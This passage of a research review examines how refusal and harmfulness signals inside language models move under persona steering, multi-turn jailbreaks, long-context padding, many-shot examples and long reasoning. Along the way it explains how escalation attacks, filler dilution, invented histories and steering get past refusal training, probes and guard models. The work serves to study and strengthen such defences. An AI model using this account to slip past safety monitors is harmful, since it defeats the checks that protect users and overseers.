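Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, provided early evidence that a model's picture of the user affects refusal. They computed vectors for user traits such as "altruistic" and "selfish" in Llama 2 13B, and tested them on 100 requests that a language model had reworded to seem less obviously harmful. The unmodified model answered 39%, and subtracting the "selfish" vector at layer 13 raised this to 52%. Describing the user in words had weaker effects. Among the positive traits, only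 "curious" significantly raised the answer rate, and most negative traits lowered it.

Subtracting a refusal vector raised the answer rate by only 7.7%, to about 42%, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that changing the user persona was more effective than steering refusal directly. That comparison no longer holds, because their refusal vector, built from yes-or-no questions about willingness to respond, was much weaker than Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions. The "selfish" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with this refusal vector, although some of the similarity came from the shared question format.

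A further test suggests that the user persona may affect how the model judges harm as well as whether it refuses. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted activations from harmful requests into a prompt that asked the model to explain the motive for each request. After they subtracted the "selfish" vector, the model described more innocent motives. For example, it explained a request for misinformation as a thought experiment to encourage critical thinking.

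*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines a wider range of user traits, grouped into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories. The traits formed distinct subspaces of a few dimensions each, rather than one general "user" direction. Projections onto directions within these subspaces predicted whether a model would refuse individual prompts, and interventions along those directions changed the user profile the model inferred.

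*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the inferred profile causes refusals, rather than only predicting them, by changing the profile while keeping the request the same. The researchers first asked a model multiple-choice questions about the users in roughly 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts, such as whether a user was acting in good faith. They then trained one map to compress the model's activation after each conversation into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. The training made the copy's answers about the user match the original's. The researchers could then edit the numbers to change what the model inferred about the user.

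In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector that shifted the model's inference about the user's intent from adversarial to benign reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Random vectors of the same size reduced them to 87% on average, as did a vector for the user's gender. About 25 of the 36 percentage points therefore seem specific to intent. But these controls do not rule out that the intent vector overlaps with a refusal or harmfulness direction.

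The intent direction also predicted refusals across 390 prompts with an AUROC of 0.94. This is weaker evidence for a separate user signal, because the only clue to the user's intent was the request itself. A model that represents a request as harmful is likely to infer that the user is adversarial.

Holmov and colleagues found that the directions for intent, hostility, trust in AI and tolerance of its errors were nearly parallel in all three of their models, with an average cosine of 0.91. This seems to conflict with the other study, which found distinct subspaces. Training data may explain part of the difference, since more than half of Holmov and colleagues' examples were adversarial prompts, in which these traits may often occur together.

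Probes trained on prompts that state a user's traits may reveal little about what a model infers from ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that stated a trait, such as having little money, and measured them with a version of F1 that weights all trait values equally. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, slightly above the chance level of 0.34.

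In behavioural studies, such information has uneven effects. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a short user biography tended to make models refuse harmful tasks more often, especially if it disclosed a mental health condition. Under an attack, the effect varied by model, and DeepSeek 3.2 refused nothing, regardless of the biography. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured wrongful refusals across 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. The personas had less effect in more capable models, and the choice of model and task significantly influenced the results. They suggest that earlier work overestimated the effects of personas.

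### What a refusal reading leaves out

Zhong and Li's steering experiment shows how much a refusal probe could miss. They added the persona at layer 20, which left the prompt's activations in all earlier layers unchanged. A refusal probe at layer 14 would therefore give the same scores for the Llama that refused 97% of harmful requests and the one that refused 2%. A persona set in a prompt could change the score at layer 14, so the gap between score and behavior may be smaller in practice. But the model's chance of refusing can differ between personas even when the refusal score is the same.

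A developer could measure the model's position on the Assistant Axis to help decide when to trust a refusal score less. This measurement could not replace the score, because many roles far from the assistant are harmless. A probe that reads what the model infers about the user's intent could be a second check, if the developer trains it on natural conversations.

A probe for a request's harmfulness should depend less on the model's own character, because the request is equally harmful whichever character answers it. The inferred user is a greater concern, since a model that assumes the user has innocent motives may also represent the request as less harmful. Researchers could test this by changing only the inferred user and comparing the harm scores for the same request.

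## How do the signals move over the turns of an attack?

In a multi-turn attack, the user approaches a harmful goal over several messages, each of which may look harmless. The last message might be "how did they make them?", and whether this is harmful depends on what "them" refers to. The harm may lie in the latest message, in the earlier messages and replies, or only in the combination.

The signals are harder to measure in an attack that spans several turns than in a single request, because a researcher has to decide how much of the history the model sees, whether to read the user's latest message or the model's reply, and whether to compare the attack with single requests or with harmless conversations. The two main studies made different choices. One found that the model's harmful replies look more harmless as the conversation grows, and the other found that attacks become easier to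 tell apart from harmless conversations.

Most of the evidence comes from three types of attack. In gradual escalation (published as Crescendo), the requests become more harmful over time and build on the model's replies. In an indirect attack (ActorAttack), the user asks about characters connected with the harmful goal and reveals the goal only late in the conversation. In a planned attack (X-Teaming), several language models work out a strategy together and then carry it out.

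### Harmful replies that look harmless

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied gradual escalation in Llama-3-8B and in a version of it hardened with circuit breakers. This defence fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful examples become perpendicular to what they were before, which disrupts the harmful output. If **h** is the original activation and **h**′ the new one, the penalty for a harmful example is

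$$L = \max(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}'))$$

A second term keeps the activations on harmless examples close to the originals. The training examples are single prompts with their replies.

The defence works well against attacks in a single message. Its developers found that an average of 3.8% succeeded, counting only attack types they had not used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated escalation attacks for each of ten harmful goals, and 54.2% succeeded against the hardened model, compared with 64.2% against the original. The 3.8% and the 54.2% are only roughly comparable because they come from different goals and judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues also sometimes disagreed with their automated judge about what counted as a success, so they carried out five attacks by hand and analysed those.

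They trained a small neural network as a probe on the individual tokens of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless replies to single prompts. It classified 99.7% of the test tokens correctly in the original model and 99.9% in the hardened one. They appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could be in both the training and test sets, which would make these figures too high.

The main experiment kept the final harmful reply the same, word for word, and changed only what came before it:

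1. They gave the model the last user message and the final reply, with no earlier history.
2. They added the previous exchange, then the one before that, until the whole conversation was present.
3. At each step, they measured the share of tokens in the final reply that the probe classified as harmful.

In both models, the share tended to fall as the history grew. In four of the five attacks, most of the fall came with the first added exchange. With the whole conversation present, the reply's tokens were closer to the harmless training data than to the harmful data. But when the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the harmful content, the probe classified many more of the same tokens as harmful.

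Two variations tested which part of the history mattered. Putting the whole history into one user message gave nearly identical results, so marking the earlier replies as the model's own made almost no difference. Preventing the final reply from drawing on the earlier replies increased the harmful share in some attacks but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

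Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attack works because no message contains explicit harm, so the activations stay in a harmless region from one turn to the next. This would also explain why circuit breakers fail to stop it, since their fine-tuning changes only activations that resemble its harmful examples. The evidence comes from five conversations, one type of attack and two versions of one model. The researchers also acknowledge that the conversations may differ from the probe's training data in some way other than harm, and that the probe may be responding to that difference.

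One such difference is conversation history. The probe's training data had none, and the study included no harmless conversations, so any history, even a harmless one, might have lowered the harmful share. However, a short harmless history seems to have little effect on the refusal signal. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a detector based on that signal flagged 93.0% of harmful requests when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed one harmless exchange on the same topic.

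*GRAF* (2025) provides some independent support for the drift. It compared harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same verbs and structure and were about the same length. A multi-turn attack moved the activations of the harmful requests towards those of the harmless ones, and adding more of the conversation history moved them slightly closer.

### How much of the drift comes from the history?

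Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured the refusal signal in Llama-3-8B during an attack that combines role-play with a multi-turn conversation. They projected the activations onto a refusal direction computed with Arditi and colleagues' method. At the final layer, the projection was 2.35 for the direct harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

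Of the total drop of 2.36, 2.22 (94%) had already happened by the first turn, when there was hardly any history. The role-play and the softer wording of the opening message probably account for most of that early drop. Li and colleagues describe a steady decay driven by the model's own compliant replies, but their two-dimensional map of the activations also shows one large jump into the region of compliance followed by small steps.

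Measuring refusal at the final layer is also questionable, because a direction there may reflect only the reply's opening words. The near-zero projection isn't typical of multi-turn attacks either. In the same model, the strongest indirect and planned attacks often succeeded while leaving the projection clearly positive.

When Li and colleagues kept the final question the same but shuffled the earlier turns, cut some of them or inserted a refusal, the model complied less often. This is causal evidence that the earlier turns affect behaviour, but not that they do so through the refusal direction. To test that, they could have restored the refusal component in the last turn and checked whether the model refused.

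### Attacks become easier to separate from harmless conversations

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez tested all three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed four directions, each as a difference in means:

| Direction | Groups compared | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmfulness | Harmful and harmless requests, each presented alone | Last token of the message |
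| Depth-matched control | The same requests, each after several harmless filler turns | Last token of the message |
| Multi-turn harmfulness | Final user messages of attacks and of harmless conversations | Last token of the message |
| Outcome | Final user messages of successful and failed attacks | End-of-turn token after the message |

The directions came from 100 pairs of goals, each with one harmful and one harmless goal on the same topic. The researchers ran each type of attack 20 times on every harmful goal, with at most ten turns per attempt. The test set had 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another source, chosen to differ from the training goals.

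To find out where the harm signal comes from, they varied what the model saw at each turn:

- the full conversation so far
- only the latest user message
- the original request, stated directly, after harmless filler turns
- the full conversation, compressed into a single user message.

The harmfulness directions separated harmful from harmless conversations only weakly in the early turns. The AUROC was substantially higher in the middle and late turns, especially for the multi-turn direction, and it increased most in gradual escalation and indirect attacks. The separation was clearest in the middle to late layers. The full conversation gave the highest AUROC, and removing the history or compressing it into one message generally lowered it. The signal at the end of the latest message therefore depends partly on the earlier turns.

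The effect of compression differs from Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that putting the history into one message changed almost nothing. The results may differ because the two studies used different tokens, and because a ranking can worsen even if a typical score stays the same. The larger study is the better guide for a probe that reads the user's message, but we can't tell from either study why the format would matter at one position and not the other.

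A direction computed from one type of attack worked moderately well on the others, though usually less well than on its own type. Transfer was weakest when it involved planned attacks. The cosine similarity between the directions was low to moderate, and the direction for planned attacks was the least similar to the other two. A large angle between two directions does not necessarily mean a large loss of AUROC, as Tsatsos found for probes moved between models.

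Husieva and Alvarez conclude that different attacks take different routes through a shared harmfulness space. The directions may also reflect how each type of attack is written. Software designed for the attack writes the harmful conversations, so any stylistic habit missing from the harmless conversations becomes part of the difference in means, even when the topics match. Comparing them with harmless conversations written by the same software in the same style would show how much of the angle between the directions comes from harm.

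### Why might separability rise?

The simplest explanation for the rising AUROC is that later messages are more explicit, which Husieva and Alvarez also consider possible. An early message in an escalation attack may be an ordinary question about history, and a probe should detect little harm in it. The rise would then come from the text of the attack, even if the model's representation of harm stayed the same.

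The multi-turn direction comes from the final messages of conversations, so it should fit late messages better than early ones. If the researchers had computed a direction for each stage, the early turns might have been easier to separate than they appeared.

Husieva and Alvarez also argue that the success of multi-turn attacks depends on a refusal signal partly separate from the harm signal, and not on suppressing the harm signal. As evidence, they report that the harmfulness directions had only weak cosine similarity with the outcome direction, and that the single-turn harmfulness direction gave a higher AUROC than the outcome direction in most settings.

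The outcome direction may be a poor substitute for a refusal direction. The researchers labelled an attack successful if a judge scored the model's last reply at least 0.5 out of 1 for harmfulness, so a failed attack may end in a vague or harmless answer instead of a refusal. The direction could also partly track the length of the attack, if successful attacks stop early while failed ones continue to the ten-turn limit.

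The recorded conversations are also a biased sample of the model's reactions. In gradual escalation, the attacking software deletes a refused message from the conversation and tries another. *PsychoPass* (2026), which analyses attacks of the same type, likewise keeps only the path the attacker finally followed. The data therefore lack many of the refusals that could have defined a refusal direction.

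The token position may also matter. Husieva and Alvarez read the outcome direction at the token that ends the user's turn, but more template tokens follow before the reply starts. In most of Arditi and colleagues' models, the best refusal direction came from the last of these template tokens. A refusal signal that forms there would be weak or absent at the end-of-turn token.

The study shows that harmful conversations remain distinguishable during attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks erase every trace of harm. But it did not change any activations, so whether strengthening the harm signal or the refusal signal in a late turn would make the model refuse is still untested.

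### Do the two findings conflict?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the model represents its harmful reply as harmless, while Husieva and Alvarez say that attacks do not hide harmfulness. Their interpretations conflict, but their measurements are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether tokens in the reply fall on the harmful side of a boundary learned from single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez tested whether the last token of the user's message scores higher in attacks than in harmless conversations, and they got their best results with a direction learned from conversations.

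A toy model in which each activation is two numbers shows how both results can occur together. Harmless inputs always have a mean of (0, 0), and each number has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A monitor trained on single requests reads only the first number and flags any value above 2. A second direction points from the harmless mean to the mean of late attack turns.

| Input | Mean of harmful inputs | Harmful inputs the monitor catches | AUROC, single-request direction | AUROC, late-turn direction |
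|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | (4, 0) | 98% | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Early turn | (1, 1) | 16% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Late turn | (0.5, 4) | 7% | 0.64 | 0.998 |

From the early turn to the late turn, the AUROC of the late-turn direction rises from 0.79 to 0.998, while the monitor's detection rate falls from 16% to 7%. Harm is easy to detect in the late turn, but mostly from a second number that the monitor does not use. A high AUROC for a direction learned from conversations therefore shows that a new probe could work, but it doesn't show that an old probe still works.

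Husieva and Alvarez's single-turn direction is closer to an existing probe, and its AUROC also generally rose over the turns. This result is more encouraging for existing probes than the toy model is. But an offset in the scores could still make a monitor with a fixed threshold miss more attacks.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives another reason the two studies could find different things in the same model. It computed several directions from the same layer, one using the last token and the others using the maximum of each activation number over all tokens. The directions were nearly perpendicular, and removing the first left the others almost intact. A boundary learned from reply tokens may likewise be largely unrelated to a direction learned from the last token of a message.

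The two studies may still disagree about the replies. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned strongly during replies to persona and rewriting attacks, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe classified most of the reply as harmless in gradual escalation attacks. The difference may come from the attacks, the models or the probes. Measuring the harm signal in both the user's message and the reply in the same conversations, with harmless conversations of similar length for comparison, would help distinguish these explanations.

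### Tests with a fixed direction

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed single-turn direction on whole conversations. Their detector uses gradients instead of activations. It pairs a user's text with a word of agreement, such as "Sure", and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that word more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between this change and the average change for known unsafe prompts. A conversation's score is the highest score of any user message or short run of consecutive messages.

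The results in Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the type of attack. When the detector scored each message separately, it distinguished 537 human-written attacks from 2,000 real chats with similar numbers of turns with an AUROC of 0.81. For 149 successful model-written escalation attacks, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. When the detector scored three messages at a time, the AUROC for these escalation attacks fell to 0.31, which means they usually scored lower than the real chats.

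This is partly because the detector never saw the model's replies, where escalation attacks may first produce the explicit harm. Llama Guard 3, which reads the text itself, had an AUROC of only 0.14 to 0.19 on the same attacks under the same restriction, so the user messages contained few obvious signs of harm. Sheta and colleagues also made the task harder by keeping some real chats with role-play tests and text resembling attacks in the comparison set.

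The detector's fixed threshold failed even where its scores still helped separate attacks from harmless chats. When it scored three messages at a time, the detector separated the human-written attacks from artificial harmless chats with an AUROC of 0.98, and from real harmless chats with an AUROC of 0.76. The threshold chosen on the artificial chats flagged 9% of those chats but 91% of the real ones, so the failure here was false alarms rather than missed attacks.

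Computing the reference from conversations did not solve the problem. In a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless chats, the new reference had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original. The sample is too small to show that the new reference was worse, but there was no sign of the strong separation that Husieva and Alvarez found in activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, with a reference computed for that model, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59, even for the human-written attacks.

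An attacker who can write the model's side of the history can cause a larger drift. In *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) preceded new requests with invented exchanges in which the model reasons its way to harmful answers. They trained probes on ordinary prompts in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, then froze the probes. With the invented exchanges added, the probes still classified nearly all harmless prompts correctly, but in most layers they missed almost all the harmful ones.

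Zhou and colleagues conclude that the histories selectively move harmful prompts into the harmless region. But an equal drop in all scores would give the same result, because the harmless prompts were already below the threshold. Their plots show both groups moving in similar directions and closer together. Measuring the AUROC of the frozen probes with the same history before harmful and harmless prompts would show how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

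## Does a longer context weaken the signal, or does its content?

When a harmful request comes late in a long input instead of on its own, the model has processed more tokens, the harmful words make up a smaller share of the input, and the earlier text may change how the model interprets the request. A developer can raise the share of harmful words by splitting the input into pieces, but this won't help if the request only makes sense in light of the earlier text.

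Three comparisons can separate these effects:

| Comparison | Length | Harmful share | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surround a harmful passage with neutral text | Rises | Falls | Neutral text added |
| Repeat the harmful passage | Rises | Stays at 100% | The same |
| Replace the earlier text with other text of equal length | The same | The same | Changes |

The first comparison alone cannot distinguish the effect of length from that of dilution, the fall in the harmful share.

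### Repeating the harmful passage

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, ran the first two comparisons on guard models such as Llama Guard 3, which label text as safe or unsafe. They inserted short passages with known labels into Wikipedia text to make inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, which gave 15 sets of results. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of unsafe passages that the guards detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on safe passages changed by only 1.3 points.

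The average for safe passages combines two opposite trends. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 15 cases because the guards became more likely to label any passage safe. At the longest lengths, ShieldGemma labelled every passage safe, including the unsafe ones. Accuracy fell in the other four cases, partly because some guards stopped giving answers in the required format, which counted as errors.

Some of the loss may come from a shift in all the scores, which would have a similar effect to raising the threshold for "unsafe". Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 66% to 14.5%, but the share of safe passages it flagged also fell, from 7.9% to 1.75%. If the scores for safe and unsafe passages follow bell curves with equal spread, resetting the threshold to flag 7.9% of safe passages again would raise detection only to about 36%. More than half of the loss would then come from the scores of safe and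 unsafe passages moving closer together.

To separate length from dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu filled the entire input with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when Wikipedia text filled the space. If the two effects add up, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points lost with Wikipedia text, and dilution for the other 33. This split is approximate because repeating the passage gives a guard more chances to detect the harm, which could hide some of the effect of length, but such repetitive text is also unusual and could lower detection for other reasons.

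Attention could dilute the signal as the context grows. The token at which a guard decides gathers information from the whole input, using attention weights that sum to 1. Suppose each token in a 100-token unsafe passage gets 20 times as much weight as a token of filler. The passage then receives 91% of the attention (2,000/2,200) when there are 200 tokens of filler, but only 6% (2,000/34,000) when there are 32,000.

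In the six guards that the researchers examined internally, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its initial level. When copies of the passage filled the input, attention to it rose. The researchers then increased attention to the passage in the 5% of attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that focused on it most consistently. An eightfold increase raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in random heads did not help. Weaker attention in these heads is therefore one cause of the missed passages, but correcting it recovers only a small part of the loss.

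Restoring the harmful text's share of the input worked better. The researchers split each input into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged it if any segment looked unsafe. With segment lengths chosen for each guard and input length, the average F1 score for unsafe passages rose from 65% to 82%. Without splitting, detection in these six guards also fell with other kinds of filler, by 41 points with real chats, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

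All these results concern separate guard models, not probes on a chat model. Chat models use attention in the same way, so dilution could also weaken the activations that a probe reads, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

### Do chat models miss a request in a long text?

Chat models refuse explicit requests in long texts much more reliably than the guards detect them. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed harmful requests inside other text and asked 15 models a neutral question about the whole. Every response was safe when there was no other text, 96% were safe with 16,000 tokens of it, and 95% were safe with 64,000. Gemini-3-flash did much worse, with only 55% of its responses safe at the longest length. A response counted as safe unless a judge rated it as fully carrying out the request, so the share of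 outright refusals may be lower.

Length mattered more when the models had to infer the harmful aim from the text. Depending on the kind of inference, 52 to 60% of responses were safe without filler, and 40 to 45% were safe at 64,000 tokens. Having to infer the aim therefore lowered the share of safe responses by 40 to 48 percentage points, and the filler lowered it by another 12 to 15. The models could usually infer harmless aims presented in the same way, so failure to find the relevant text is unlikely to explain most of the unsafe responses.

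The difference between the guards and the chat models may come partly from their different tasks. A chat model has to find the request and determine how to respond to it, while a guard gives one verdict on the whole text. Many of the chat models are also much larger than the guards.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to list the harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They varied the harmful share separately, from 5 to 50%. The models found a smaller fraction of the harmful sentences in longer prompts, which suggests that length has an effect of its own. But at a fixed share, a longer prompt also contains more harmful sentences to list, which makes the task harder. At a 5% share and about 30 tokens per sentence, the shortest prompts contain one harmful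 sentence and the longest contain ten.

### Agents and meaningless padding

Refusals can rise or fall even when the added text is meaningless. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on harmful and harmless tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens.

As the input grew longer, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half the original rate according to its results. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the input approached its maximum length, then jumped.

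These changes are hard to attribute to a safety signal, because the agents also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may decline it or produce nothing useful without recognising the harm.

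The kind of padding and its position also affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or encyclopaedia articles than when it was random tokens, and the fewest when it was descriptions of other tasks. In GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. The researchers suggest that an agent handles its instructions better when they are close to where it starts to act.

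### Factual answers that change sides

The clearest evidence that content can change a signal comes from work on factuality. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B and followed it through conversations:

1. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" correct for half of them.
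2. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer.
3. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to recognise the true answers, and used the rest to choose the best layer.
4. They placed the questions and answers after a conversation and applied the same probe.

They summarised the results in a margin score:

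$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's score, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the true and false answers to question *q*. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. An offset shared by both scores cancels out in the subtraction, so a negative margin means that false answers now tend to score higher than true ones, which a new threshold can't correct.

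The first test was a short game. The user declared "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, and two examples followed. The announcement alone greatly reduced the margin, and the examples made it negative. The model's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99% to 12%. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped. These directions had apparently captured which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true or ethical one.

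Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it had to identify true answers whether or not the model was playing the game. They then tested the new probe on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's subject.

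Length cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of question followed the same conversation. The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the conversation about chakras, it still answered 95% of the general science questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

### A role, a script or a story

The flip seems to depend on the role the model is playing. The researchers replayed both conversations from existing scripts as though Gemma had written them, but the results were similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In another script, two copies of a model argued opposite sides of whether they were conscious, and the margin moved back and forth as the speaker changed. A gradual effect of length would not produce that pattern.

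The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin regained much of what it had lost but did not become positive again. The exchange also reduced the margin on general questions, which the researchers had not expected.

Stories had much weaker effects. After the model appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversation on the same subject. This may be because the model is less likely to adopt views expressed in text that is clearly fiction.

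The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and almost absent in the 4-billion one. The smallest model may use its context less. The opposite-day result also held in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the harder questions too poorly for the researchers to test it on the longer conversations.

The effect of steering can also reverse. The original direction came from activations after the model had answered, so the researchers computed a separate one at the token before the answer. Without a conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed answers towards "yes". A steering vector that works in one long conversation may therefore not work in another.

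### Could a harm signal flip too?

None of these experiments used harmful requests, so any conclusion about refusal is an inference. The researchers tested only factuality in the long conversations, and they tested the ethics direction only in the opposite-day game, before they had made their method more robust.

If harmfulness behaves like factuality, a long role-play that treats a dangerous activity as routine could make later requests about that activity look harmless to the probe, while unrelated harmful requests still score high. A developer who tested the probe after the same role-play with only unrelated requests would miss the problem. A better test would use the same history followed by harmful and harmless requests, some on the subject of the conversation and some on other subjects.

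There are also reasons to expect a harm signal to be more stable. The factuality probe reads an answer attributed to the model, so its result depends on the role the model is playing, whereas a harm probe usually reads the user's request. In Chua and colleagues' study, persona framing suppressed Llama's refusal signal in the prompt, but its harm signal was still present.

### Long dialogues can raise or lower refusals

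*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models with eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, the models gradually went back to refusing as they do without an assigned character. To measure this, the researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue, and added the same XSTest questions at each point.

Some dialogues consisted of interview questions about the character, and others of ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip. Refusals of harmful requests rose in both, but refusals of harmless requests rose only in the interviews. The researchers offer one possible explanation, that the growing dialogue dilutes the description of the character. Dilution would then make the model safer, because it would weaken the influence of the persona and not that of the harmful request.

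*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found the opposite trend. When an adversarial user persisted after the models' first refusals, the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% to roughly 45% by the eleventh turn. Meanwhile, a growing share of the user's messages looked safe when judged individually. If only the latest message mattered, the responses should have become safer too. The earlier requests and the models' partial concessions probably contributed to the decline, although the paper notes that its results do not show that accumulated context was the only cause.

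The number of turns is therefore a poor predictor of refusals. Models playing a character refused more after a hundred rounds of travel plans and recipes, while models refused less after about ten rounds of pressure. Neither study measured activations, so we don't know whether the harm signal changed along with the refusals.

### How the directions change in long inputs

Few studies have measured a refusal or harmfulness direction as the context grows, and none found for this report separately varies the context's length, its content and the share of it that is harmful. *ALTSTEER* found that one harmless exchange hardly affected the refusal signal, but one exchange is a very short conversation history.

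Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked a model's activations for a fixed harmful question as they placed more examples of answered harmful questions before it. They first mapped activations for isolated harmful and harmless prompts in two dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed question's activations moved progressively from the harmful region to the harmless region as the number of examples rose from one to 16.

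The study had no control with the same number of harmless examples, so the movement could come partly from length. It also did not report where harmless questions would move after the same examples, so it is unclear whether harmful and harmless questions shift by the same amount or move closer together.

Its defence is better evidence that content matters. The researchers added one example of a harmful question being refused after the user's question, and this substantially reduced the attack's success. The example made the input even longer, so length alone can't explain why the model stops refusing.

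### Long reasoning

Reasoning models can produce a long context by themselves because they write out their thinking before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B after different amounts of harmless reasoning about an unrelated problem. They first checked that the direction controls refusal. With the direction ablated, the model answered 91% of harmful requests, up from 11%, and with it added, the model answered 1% of harmless requests, down from 94%.

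They then cut the reasoning to six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, the component along the refusal direction fell for harmful requests, most strongly in the late layers, but changed little for harmless ones, so the gap between the two narrowed. GPT-OSS-20B had a similar pattern.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to dilution, but one of their measurements suggests that dilution is not the only cause. They compared the attention given to the harmful request with the attention given to the unrelated problem as the reasoning grew and the text of both parts stayed the same. If the new tokens had only taken a share of the attention, both parts would have lost the same proportion and the ratio between them would have stayed constant, as in the arithmetic for the guard models. Instead, the ratio fell. The model may have focused increasingly on the unrelated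 problem, or the growing distance may have affected attention to the two parts differently.

When a model reasons about the harmful request itself, the refusal signal need not fade with length. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often answer harmful requests, the probe's score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

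The earlier reasoning contributed to the sharp drop, although the drop does not look like gradual dilution. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and refusals rose. A small set of attention heads also pushed the activations away from refusal at the point of the drop. Ablating 3% of heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

Individual sentences can also change the signals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tracked a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, sentence by sentence. After the model wrote a sentence in which it talked itself into complying, its activations moved towards compliance and away from perceived harmfulness. The researchers then had the model rewrite such sentences until they no longer contained this reasoning, and compared the two versions. This is close to the third comparison in the table at the start of this section, because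 only one sentence changes and the earlier text stays the same. However, they used 102 examples in which the original sentence had already moved both signals in the expected direction, so the comparison may overstate the typical effect.

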